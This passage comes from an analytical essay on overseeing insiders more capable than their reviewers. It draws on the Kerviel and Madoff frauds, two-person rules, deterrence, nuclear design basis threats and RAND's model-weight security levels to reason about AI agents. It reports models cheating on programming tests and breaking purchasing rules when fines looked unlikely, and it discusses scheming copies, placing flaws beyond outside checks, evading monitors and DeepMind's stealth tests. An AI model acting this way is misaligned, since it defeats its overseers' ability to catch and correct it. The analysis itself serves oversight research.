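Yet phone calls alone would have missed most of the fraud. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that Kerviel used to hide his risk, and only two named an outside bank. Another 202 named parts of the Société Générale group, and 743 had a placeholder or nothing where the other party's name should have been, so there was nobody to phone. The bank needed a rule that no trade could reduce a trader's measured risk until a named party had confirmed it. Société Générale acknowledges that it had no controls on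 cancelled trades or placeholder names at the time, and that such controls would probably have revealed the fraud.

If the bank had picked 1 in every 100 new trades at random and immediately required proof that the other party existed, the chance of missing all 947 fictitious trades would have been less than 1 in 10,000. This figure depends on how many trades were fictitious and what share of trades the bank checked, not on how well anyone understood Kerviel's strategy.

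The bank's clearing broker, which handled payments on the real bets, also sent the bank an independent daily statement of the deposits each account required. In early November 2007, an account used only for Kerviel's main trading portfolios made up as much as 60% of the deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division owed the broker in Frankfurt. The team that received the statements was responsible for covering the total, so it never analysed the accounts separately and didn't know whose account this was. It could have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic and a list of account holders.

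Lack of expertise only partly explains the Kerviel case. Kerviel's last manager had no specific knowledge of trading and trusted his traders to answer questions. But he also neglected to check the database of each day's trades, and the inspectors think checking it would have let him detect the fraud. Some staff couldn't judge what Kerviel told them, while others probably could have but didn't try.

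### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran his own firm, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined from outside, so he was not an insider. His case is still useful because SEC staff had to review the work of someone who knew far more about trading than they did, and because investigators later examined the staff's mistakes in detail.

Madoff told clients that he earned them steady profits by trading shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. He confessed in December 2008. In August 2009, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that any improper connection with the Madoff family had influenced the SEC staff's work. The inspector general told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) that the SEC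 had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business.

Many of the SEC staff were inexperienced. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that some of them accepted Madoff's claim that he timed the market by "gut feel". Staff also caught him in contradictions, but mostly responded by asking him to explain. The Washington Times (2009) quotes Kotz saying that they "simply just didn't have the skills to match up with him".

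They didn't need to match his skills to find out whether he was trading at all. Other organisations held records that could have answered the question, and SEC staff came close to using them several times:

| Occasion | Independent source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Examination, 1992 | The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps records of share ownership | Obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
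| First examination of 2004–05 | The NASD, the securities industry's own regulator | Drafted a request for trade data but did not send it, saying that the data would take too long to review |
| Second examination of 2004–05 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account had no activity in the period, but did not follow up |
| Investigation opened in 2006 | The NASD | Learned that Madoff held no options on the date in question, but took no further steps |
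| Same investigation | The European firms with which Madoff said he traded | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

Madoff expected an outside check to expose him. In May 2006 he gave investigators his DTC account number and assumed they would phone DTC the following Monday. "I thought it was the end game, over," he later told Kotz's office, according to The Royal Gazette. The investigators never called DTC, and the fraud continued for another two and a half years.

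Twice, the staff made an outside check and received an answer that should have alarmed them, but they may not have recognised its importance. The SEC's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations* concludes that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm supposedly carried out and settled its trades, and that this contributed to their failure. Outside checks therefore require some knowledge, in this case of where trades leave records and what it means when those records are missing. This is much easier to learn than how to judge an options strategy, and it doesn't become harder as the person under review becomes a better trader. The remedies Kotz was considering included training examiners in how trades settle and requiring them to check a sample of trades with an independent party whenever someone alleged fraud. Because Madoff's trades were imaginary, checking a single trade might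 have been enough to expose him.

Review also worked when the reviewers had the relevant expertise. Several private firms considered investing with Madoff and decided against it, although they had no legal power to demand his records. Some thought that such a simple strategy couldn't produce such steady profits. Others doubted that anyone was on the other side of so many options trades. They relied on the same warning signs that the SEC had considered and dismissed.

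The SEC's reviews also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured some of them. A review that is unlikely to catch bad work can be worse than no review, because people who rely on it may take more risks. Gaube and colleagues have a similar concern that badly designed oversight of AI makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

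### Having enough reviewers for AI work

Overseers can check much of what AI agents do against outside evidence. If an agent reports that it ran an experiment 50 times, the overseer can count the runs in the computing records. If it reports that a change made a program twice as fast, someone can time the program. In each case, the overseer has to get the evidence from a source the agent can't edit, whereas the SEC staff got DTC's records from Madoff.

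Such checks still take time and money, and AI systems produce a lot of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight demand, which is how much oversight a research process needs, from oversight capacity, which is an organisation's ability to provide it. Capacity includes both understanding of the process and resources such as staff and monitoring tools. Because an organisation may not use all of its capacity, the paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved.

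Demand outgrew capacity at Société Générale without AI, as trading volumes in Kerviel's division doubled in a year while the team that processed the trades was short of staff. The SEC, by contrast, had the capacity to phone DTC about Madoff's account but didn't. Hiring more examiners of the same kind might not have helped, because the existing ones already had the account number.

For AI, the volume of work and the reviewer's lack of expertise make each other's effects worse. Suppose that reviewing work takes a tenth as long as doing it. At the rates of agent activity that OpenAI reported, a researcher there would have needed about 25 minutes a day to review everything in May 2026, and about four and a half hours in October, when each researcher's agents did 5.7 working days of activity per day. If the agents' work also became harder to follow, so that reviewing it took a fifth as long as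 doing it, the researcher would need nine hours a day. These reviewing rates are invented, but review time is the volume of work multiplied by the time each piece takes to review, so a modest rise in both can overwhelm a reviewer who used to manage comfortably.

Chan and colleagues say automation could also help oversight. Researchers who no longer write code have more time for oversight, although they may spend it on making AI more capable instead. AI agents leave more extensive logs than people do, and AI tools can do some of the reviewing. But companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be larger, and they propose that companies measure them, for example by recording how much time researchers spend on oversight.

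They also propose recording what share of AI-produced work turns out to have defects, and comparing work that received more and less oversight. If code that an engineer has read carefully fails as often as code that nobody has read, expert review is probably achieving little. The comparison would be fairer if the company chose at random which work to review carefully, since it would otherwise tend to give the riskiest work the most attention. Even then, work containing a flaw that an AI system had hidden well would count as good until the flaw caused harm.

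### Machine-checked mathematics

Software can check mathematical proofs without relying on records or witnesses. An author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, checks that every step follows from accepted rules. Lean's core checker applies the same rules whether the author is a student or an AI system far more capable than any living mathematician, so reviewers don't have to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

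On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

The same model wrote all of the manuscripts, so the gap between author and reader is similar with or without a Lean proof, but a Lean proof makes the reviewer's task much smaller. The computer checks the argument, and the specialist only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Without a Lean proof, a specialist has to follow the whole argument and might miss a subtle mistake. Reviewing 722 manuscripts this way, at one a week, would take one specialist about 14 years.

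Reviewing a theorem's statement can still take care, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. For example, it will accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is divisible by seven, which is true but useless because there are no such numbers. Few people would miss this flaw, but a similar one could be much harder to see in a theorem that rests on hundreds of technical definitions. If the AI system also wrote the definitions, the reviewer needs enough expertise to judge them. This usually takes much less expertise than judging the proof, though it could become difficult if the system invents concepts that nobody else has studied.

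### Work without a specification

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The hard part is writing a complete specification. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company can add that the output must contain the same customers as the input, but a program could satisfy both conditions and still send a copy of the list to a stranger unless the specification rules that out.

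An honest programmer wouldn't do this, so with ordinary staff a company can leave such things out of the specification. With an untrustworthy author, it has to think of every kind of harm in advance, and a more capable author may know of harms that haven't occurred to the reviewer. Restricting what the program can access helps, because a program with no network connection can't send the list anywhere, even if the specification doesn't forbid it.

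Most work in an organisation has no formal specification. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a good research plan or a fair assessment of a colleague. Such work often contains claims that someone can check, such as a figure in a budget or a quotation from a contract, but an author can mislead without making any false statements by choosing what to leave out. Outcomes may eventually reveal bad advice, but this can take years, and the reviewer may not be able to tell bad advice from bad luck. A second approver would not add much if they understood the work no better than the first.

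The effect of an expertise gap therefore depends on how much of the work outside checks cover. Suppose outside checks cover a share c of the places where a flaw could be and catch a share q of the flaws there, while expert review catches a share r of the flaws everywhere else. If flaws occur at random, then

share of flaws caught = c × q + (1 − c) × r

If c is 30%, q is 95% and r is 70%, the reviewers catch about 78% of flaws. If the author becomes so much more expert that r falls to 10%, they catch about 36%. Most of that 36% comes from outside checks, and the total would still be 28.5% if expert review caught nothing.

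This minimum applies to honest mistakes. An author who wants a flaw to survive and knows which parts of the work receive outside checks will put it somewhere else. The reviewers' chance of catching it is then only r, or 10% in the example, even though they catch ordinary errors more than three times as often. A company that judged its review process by the number of mistakes it caught would overestimate its ability to catch sabotage.

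Outside checks still limit such an author, because a flaw that has to get past them may do less damage. A trader whose every trade needs confirmation might mislead his manager about market conditions, but he could not hide €49 billion. An organisation can use this when deciding which work to give a system it doesn't trust. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. A company could base such a list partly on whether an outside check covers the most harmful ways the work could go wrong. By that standard, it might let an AI system prove theorems far beyond its staff's understanding before letting it decide which safety problems the staff should work on.

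## Separation of duties and deterrence when the insiders are copies

A second approver who understands the work no better than the first can still help against dishonesty, because a dishonest insider then needs an accomplice. Armed forces rely on this when they handle nuclear weapons. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the US Air Force wants to prevent a lone person from carrying out an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. American missile silos have two keys, too far apart for one person to turn both. In Russia, according to the Stimson Center's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability*, a supervisor watches two people during any work on a warhead.

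Separation of duties works because corrupt employees are rare and mostly independent of each other, so the second person doesn't have to be cleverer than the first.

### How much protection a second person adds

Suppose that a share p of employees are corrupt and an organisation assigns two people to a sensitive task. Then

chance that both are corrupt = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two people. It is 0 if one person's corruption tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they are always both corrupt or both honest. The first term is the chance that two corrupt people end up together by luck, and the second is the extra chance that comes from whatever links them. If p is 1%:

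| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both are corrupt | If one is corrupt, chance that the other is too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | 50.5% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100% |

Adding a second person makes the danger 100 times smaller if employees are independent, but adding any number of people makes no difference if the correlation between them is 1.

Real colleagues are never quite independent, and a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the danger to about 1 in 5,000. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards conspired to assassinate her after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, which had presumably angered them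 both. Two people can also act together without either being corrupt. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers, so in 2004 robbers kidnapped both managers' families and took £26 million.

An organisation can weaken some of these links by choosing the second person at random. A corrupt employee who can choose their own approver may choose an ally. If 10 of the organisation's 1,000 employees are corrupt, a random draw would give that employee a corrupt approver less than 1% of the time.

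A capable insider may be able to deceive an honest approver. In *Control & Computer Security*, Shlegeris says Edward Snowden asked colleagues for access to systems he couldn't open himself, claiming he needed it for his job. Kelly replies that a shared password would no longer be enough, because classified systems now require further proof of identity. Even with that requirement, a more persuasive insider would be better at getting an honest colleague to approve something harmful.

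### When the second person is a copy

Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares disloyal employees with schemers, AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims. According to the paper, it is very unlikely that even 10% of a company's employees are spies. But if a model schemes in one context, it may well scheme in others, so a company can't expect to catch it by having copies check each other's work.

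Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so they may share any fault that training produced. Their failures can still be less than perfectly correlated, because each copy receives different instructions and material. Even in the Hugging Face attack, some 500 agents did not join the roughly 700 that did.

An experiment on cheating gives a rough idea of how similarly copies of a model behave. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and a test that contradicted it. The models could pass every test only by breaking a rule. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

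Suppose a company picks one of these five models at random and runs two copies on separate tasks. If the first copy cheats, the chance that the second does too is about 74%. If the second agent is instead one of the other four models, the chance is about 36%. In the formula, the correlation between copies is about 0.54, assuming each model's attempts vary independently around its own average.

The models may have cheated because they misjudged what the user wanted, not because they were disloyal. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, the models cheated in none of 280 attempts. A reviewing copy with the same misunderstanding could still approve the work. However, the three models that cheated recognised the contradiction in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27% of attempts. A copy whose only job was to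 look for such problems might have reported more of them, but the experiment did not test this.

### Checkers from different developers

Another developer's model can do the checking, but it may make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On one public leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points there, and by about 7 on another leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so using another developer's model could become less effective as AI improves.

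A company might do better to measure how different its models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how much space a compression program saves when the answers are stored together. Pairs that shared less structure tended to make fewer of the same mistakes on separate tests. After an adjustment for chance, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar ones, which is a useful reduction but still far from independence.

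How a company combines its checkers' judgments also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, because the models often made the same mistake. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others could outvote it. Under a two-person rule, either checker can stop an action. Giving each of 15 checkers that veto would stop more bad actions than a majority vote, but it would also block a lot of legitimate work.

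These studies measure shared mistakes, so they don't show how often two developers' models would both be willing to let misconduct pass. Separate training should make shared aims less likely, but developers use similar data and methods.

The remedy also depends on other developers having a model that is good enough. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked down more accurate models because it counted correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A checker far less capable than the model it checks would presumably object to a lot of good work, and staff might get used to overruling it. This needn't be a serious problem when leading models are close together, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were on Epoch's index. But a company whose unreleased model is well ahead of its competitors' may find that only copies of that model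 can follow its work.

### Deterrence as a calculation

Separation of duties makes misconduct harder to carry out, whereas deterrence tries to make it a bad bargain. Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, which introduced the standard economic model, assumes that people offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. In a simplified version, which ignores attitudes to risk, an insider will misbehave if

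gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose that stealing a file is worth 100 to an employee and the penalty is a loss of 500. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected loss is 150, and the theft isn't worthwhile. If greater skill reduces the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 50, and the theft becomes worthwhile. To deter this employee, the organisation would have to raise the penalty above 1,000, or above 10,000 if the chance of detection were 1%.

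Harsher penalties seem to be a poor substitute for detection, even with ordinary offenders. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, for example, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and became liable to much heavier adult sentences. An insider who is more capable than the security team is harder to catch, which weakens the more effective of these two deterrents.

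Greater ability can also make human insiders easier to deter, because capable employees often have better careers to lose. In Becker's model, a higher income from legal work makes crime less attractive. Nagin adds that the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social standing may be far worse for an offender than the official punishment. Both can begin with an arrest, whatever sentence follows.

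### Finding a penalty for an AI system

An AI system has no career or family, and it may have nothing else an overseer could threaten. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Developers could try to give agents these values, but an agent that valued money might have a conflict of interest with its employer, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

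*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that deterrence can work on an agent that pursues goals, even if it has no feelings, because it can respond to incentives that affect those goals. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists possible sanctions, including disabling an agent, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it, but warns that they would be difficult to design.

Even then, the overseer has to make sure the penalty reaches the right subject. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that after one agent's identity is punished, someone can create a new instance to commit the same crime. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes arrangements in which new agents inherit a reputation from their creators, which would make it harder to escape a sanction by making copies. An inherited reputation might discourage the people who run the agents, but it would deter a copy only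 if its goals depended on what happened to other copies.

Current models can weigh a penalty against a gain, but telling them the penalty and the odds of detection can make them less likely to follow a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on buying printer toner for a simulated company. A regulation required the company to use certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the researchers stated the rule as a command without mentioning a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that the fine was $2,400 and that an audit was unlikely to flag the purchase, it complied only 34% of the time. Five models still complied every time, and the other six became less compliant to varying degrees.

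The fine would have fallen on the company, so the experiment didn't test whether a model avoids penalties to itself. It suggests that stating a rule with a weak penalty can deter less than stating the rule alone, because some models then treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

Ozer and Nti tested whether the chance of detection deters agents by telling some of them that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in the main experiment, the warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. In a later exploratory run, another model, Kimi K3, had a cheating rate of 95% without the warning and 43% with it. The warning named no penalty, so Kimi K3 may have treated it as a hint about what the user wanted.

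A model with long-term aims might be easier to deter, since retraining or shutdown could stop it from achieving them. But such a model would have a reason to behave well until it was unlikely to be caught. Deterrence would delay misconduct until the capability gap had grown, which helps only if the overseer uses the time to improve.

### Limited attempts

The risk of dismissal or prosecution also limits how many attempts a human insider gets. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that the overseer notices a failed attempt and removes the insider, then for an insider who keeps trying

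chance of eventual success = s / (s + (1 − s)c)

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the overseer notices every failure, the insider's overall chance is also 5%. If the overseer notices only one failure in ten, the insider's chance rises to 34%, and at one in a hundred, it rises to 84%. The limit on attempts therefore depends on detection, and a more capable insider may evade it by hiding its failures.

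With AI systems, noticing a failure may not end the attempts. A commenter on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* observes that a company that dismisses one of 100 software developers loses about 1% of its developers. If 100 agents run on the same model, any remedy affects all of them. Shlegeris raised the same difficulty with Kelly. Once the FBI suspected Robert Hanssen, he noted, it could move him to a post without sensitive access, but a company can't easily dismiss its whole workforce at once. The company may be tempted to fix the immediate problem and keep the model running, which would give the other copies more attempts.

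### Greater ability and not being human

Some of these failures come from the capability gap, while others would occur even if the AI system were no more capable than its overseer. We can tell them apart by comparing a brilliant human thief with 100 copies of a program as capable as an average clerk.

The thief may evade detection and talk an honest colleague into signing, but she still has a career to lose, and a colleague chosen at random is still unlikely to be corrupt. The copies are no harder to detect than a human clerk, but they may all have the same fault, and the threat of dismissal may mean nothing to them. Their failure to check each other is therefore not evidence that the capability gap between the insiders and the security team has become too large.

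The two problems need different remedies. Better monitoring software can help a company detect the thief more often, but it won't make the copies independent or give them something to lose. To deal with that, the company would need to use people or different models as checkers and rely less on threats. A highly capable model could pose both problems at once, for example if its copies could coordinate without communicating, which Redwood Research lists as a possible superhuman ability.

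### Spies and schemers

Redwood Research asks how hard it would be for an AI company to prevent serious harm if it did have spies among its staff or schemers among its models. The comparison includes several advantages for the overseer of an AI system:

| | Human spies | AI schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are disloyal | Very unlikely to reach 10% | Possibly every copy |
| Private life | Can plan and meet outside work | The company can try to control what they see and whom they contact |
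| Test scenarios | Difficult to run | Easier to run in many variations, because the company can erase the model's memory |
| Effect of one detection | Other spies may escape notice | May help enormously against the other copies |
| Number of actions | Fewer | Many more, among which a harmful one can be hard to find |
| Physical access | Can tamper with hardware | Might persuade people to do it |
| Abilities | Fairly well understood | Might include superhuman skills that the company has not discovered |

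Models' lack of a private life should remain useful as the capability gap grows, because an overseer can control what a model reads without being cleverer than the model. But a more capable model may infer more from the same material. It can also plan more without writing anything down, as GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning suggest, so the company would see less of what the model did with the information.

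Test scenarios, or sting operations, are a larger advantage at human parity. Employers send their staff fake phishing emails, but Kelly has never heard of anyone losing their job for falling for one. An employer needs grounds for suspicion before running anything closer to a real sting on a person, while a developer can run one on a model without them. Entrapment is also less of a concern, because the developer wants to know what would make the model misbehave, not whether it deserves punishment. This advantage shrinks if more capable models are better at recognising tests.

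Erasing a model's memory works no matter how capable the model is, as long as it can't leave information where a later copy will find it. Erasure makes tests repeatable. It also prevents the model from learning from its failed attempts, which partly makes up for the fact that nobody can end its career. But it weakens deterrence, because a copy that keeps no memories has no personal record to protect.

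The same correlation that undermines the two-person rule makes a single detection more valuable. A developer that catches one copy of a model can run experiments on that model to find out when and why it misbehaves, whereas an employer that catches one spy learns little about the rest of its staff. If the copies commit 1,000 harmful acts and the overseer has a 0.5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is more than 99%. If the model's greater ability lowers the chance per act to 0.01%, the chance of noticing any falls to about 10%, and it could be lower still if every copy exploited the same weakness in the monitoring. This advantage can therefore persist even when the model is considerably more capable than the overseer, but it disappears if the overseer hardly ever notices anything, and some of the harm may come before the first detection.

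Redwood Research tentatively estimates an 80% chance that spies become a problem before AI makes human workers obsolete, and a 25% chance that schemers do. It considers schemers more worrying if they appear, and thinks defences against spies would not be enough to stop them, although companies could extend many of those defences.

A company might face a human spy and a scheming model at the same time. Redwood Research thinks the two would find it hard to cooperate if the company regularly ran sting operations on both employees and models, because neither could be sure that an offer from the other was genuine. This could still work if the model were considerably more capable than the security team, as long as the fake offers were realistic, since a model that can't tell a real spy from a tester takes a risk by answering either. The uncertainty is less of an obstacle for two spies, who can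 get to know each other outside work, or for two copies of a model, which may already have the same aims.

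## Security claims that name the adversary they are meant to stop

None of the measures described so far would stop every insider, so an organisation that claims to be secure has to say against whom. Older security fields do this routinely. For example, the maker of a safe promises that it will resist a burglar with ordinary tools for a certain number of minutes. Other people can check this claim and tell when it no longer holds because burglars have better tools.

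### The design basis threat

The owners of US nuclear plants must be able to defend them with "high assurance" against an adversary described in writing, known as a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had such descriptions in its regulations since 1979 and reviews them regularly.

The current rule, 10 CFR 73.1, covers both sabotage that could release radiation and theft of weapons-usable material. The text in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* tells plants to assume the following:

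| Attribute | What the plant must assume |
|---|---|
| Training and motive | Well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge | Enough to find the equipment or locations that matter |
| Tactics | Force, stealth or deception, by one group or several, through one entrance or many |
| Equipment | Automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and land and water vehicles |
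| Inside help | Someone who supplies information, lets attackers in, disables alarms or joins the fighting |
| Further threats | An internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land or water, and a cyber attack |

Some types of licensee may leave out the vehicles and vehicle bombs, so the adversary depends partly on what the licensee is protecting.

The rule treats insiders both as accomplices of an outside force and as a threat of their own. An older version, reproduced on the legal website Chan Robles, included "an employee (in any position)" in the internal threat, so a plant couldn't assume that its managers or guards were loyal. But the public text describes the outside attackers in much more detail than the insider. It describes the accomplice as "knowledgeable" but doesn't specify how skilled the internal threat is, much like the American insider-threat standards of 2012. The International Atomic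 Energy Agency, which recommends design basis threats to governments, also includes both insiders and outsiders in its definition.

In April 2003, the NRC ordered plant owners to defend against a tougher adversary. NRC (2005) proposed turning those orders into a general rule, which the NRC later issued as *Design Basis Threat*. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, the revised threat included attacks by land, water and internet, but not by air.

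The design basis threat leaves out air attacks, but Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) records that a separate NRC rule of 2009 required reactors to have procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for limiting fires. An owner therefore has to prepare for an attack by airliner but doesn't have to be able to shoot one down. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses reactor owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which leaves foreign armies to the government. A related section in eCFR makes owners responsible for threats "up to and including" the design basis threat, and somebody else has to deal with most threats beyond it.

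### Security levels for AI models

RAND (2024), the American research organisation, applied a similar idea to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and ability. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and estimated, with the experts' help, how feasible each was for each class. They then proposed five security levels:

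| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum, so an attacker can fall between two of them. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to research ideas, which can leak in a brief conversation. The report calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". RAND describes what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, and the company has to decide which attacker to plan for.

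Even the highest level, level 5, does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first detailed standard for that level. It describes level 5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

The talk *Security* places insiders with crime syndicates at level 3. This makes sense for people because a disloyal employee has valuable access but usually lacks a state's hacking skills. An AI system could combine an employee's access with the skills of a state hacking team, and no level describes that combination. The classes may also shift over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, expects AI to make less well-resourced attackers more powerful. If amateurs can eventually do what only syndicates could do in 2024, a company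 that changes nothing will drop to a lower security level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals of each of RAND's levels but not RAND's detailed list of measures. It also adds a level, "2+", which uses measures such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams to give extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

DeepMind recommends level 2+ security for a model that could help groups with low to medium resources make biological or chemical weapons. It reasons that the groups that would benefit most probably couldn't steal the model, because they are less capable than RAND's third class of attackers. It recommends the same level for a model that would greatly help hackers, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want one. DeepMind thinks that stronger security would slow innovation too much and that society could adapt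 to a theft. The claim is limited, as nuclear security claims are, but in this case nobody has agreed to deal with the states.

DeepMind recommends RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but says that the whole industry would have to adopt it. The framework uses these levels here too, partly to stop a model from stealing itself. DeepMind acknowledges in a footnote that RAND did not design them specifically for this case, and says it uses them because nothing better is available.

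### DeepMind's argument from inability

Unlike a thief, who has to get the weights out, an AI insider can do harm through the work it already does. The closest equivalent to a design basis threat for this danger is a safety case that DeepMind researchers published in May 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm inside the company even if it was scheming, and did not try to show that it had good intentions.

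Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument in detail. Its main steps are:

1. Ordinary oversight of employees stops all but the most skilled of them from doing severe harm.
2. The company oversees the model at least as well as it oversees employees.
3. To do severe harm, the model would therefore need to be as good as the most skilled people at stealth, meaning acting without the overseer noticing. It would also need basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment.
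4. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.
5. The model therefore can't do severe harm, so the risk from scheming is acceptable.

The adversary in this argument is an employee who is good at evading oversight but not among the very best. The last three steps are valid because, if severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The argument also avoids the hardest problem in vetting, since DeepMind doesn't have to know the model's goals.

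Barrett and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to show that a model lacks both stealth and situational awareness. A model with stealth but little situational awareness might find what it needs to know in its instructions. One with situational awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. In either case, the model would not need the ability it lacks, and the third step would be false.

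### How DeepMind tested the model

DeepMind's researchers wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking rules, while another system occasionally checks on it. Other stealth tests measure whether the model can cover up a forbidden act or get past a monitor. Most of the awareness tests give the model a task it can finish only by noticing and removing a restriction on itself.

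Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough for DeepMind to call it "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). Overall it performed much like the Gemini 2.5 models, and DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the level of concern.

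That conclusion mattered because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts accepted that users might encounter such deception in rare cases, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

How much the tests should reassure us is harder to judge. DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each challenge. A model that fails all 50 could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Barrett and colleagues observe that engineers usually want a system that could do severe harm to have around a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

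The number of tests also overstates the evidence. By the reviewers' count, nine of the eleven awareness tests measure the same ability, which leaves about three distinct tests. Suppose an aware model has a 30% chance of failing each distinct test for an unrelated reason, such as poor tool use. It would fail all of eleven distinct tests about once in 560,000 tries, but all of three about once in 37.

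The comparison with people is also weak. DeepMind's argument requires knowing how good the most skilled people are, but it tested few people, and its researchers advised readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt". On one of the stealth tests, models changed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The reviewers doubt that this test mainly measures stealth, but the result offers little reassurance about oversight that relies on human judgement.

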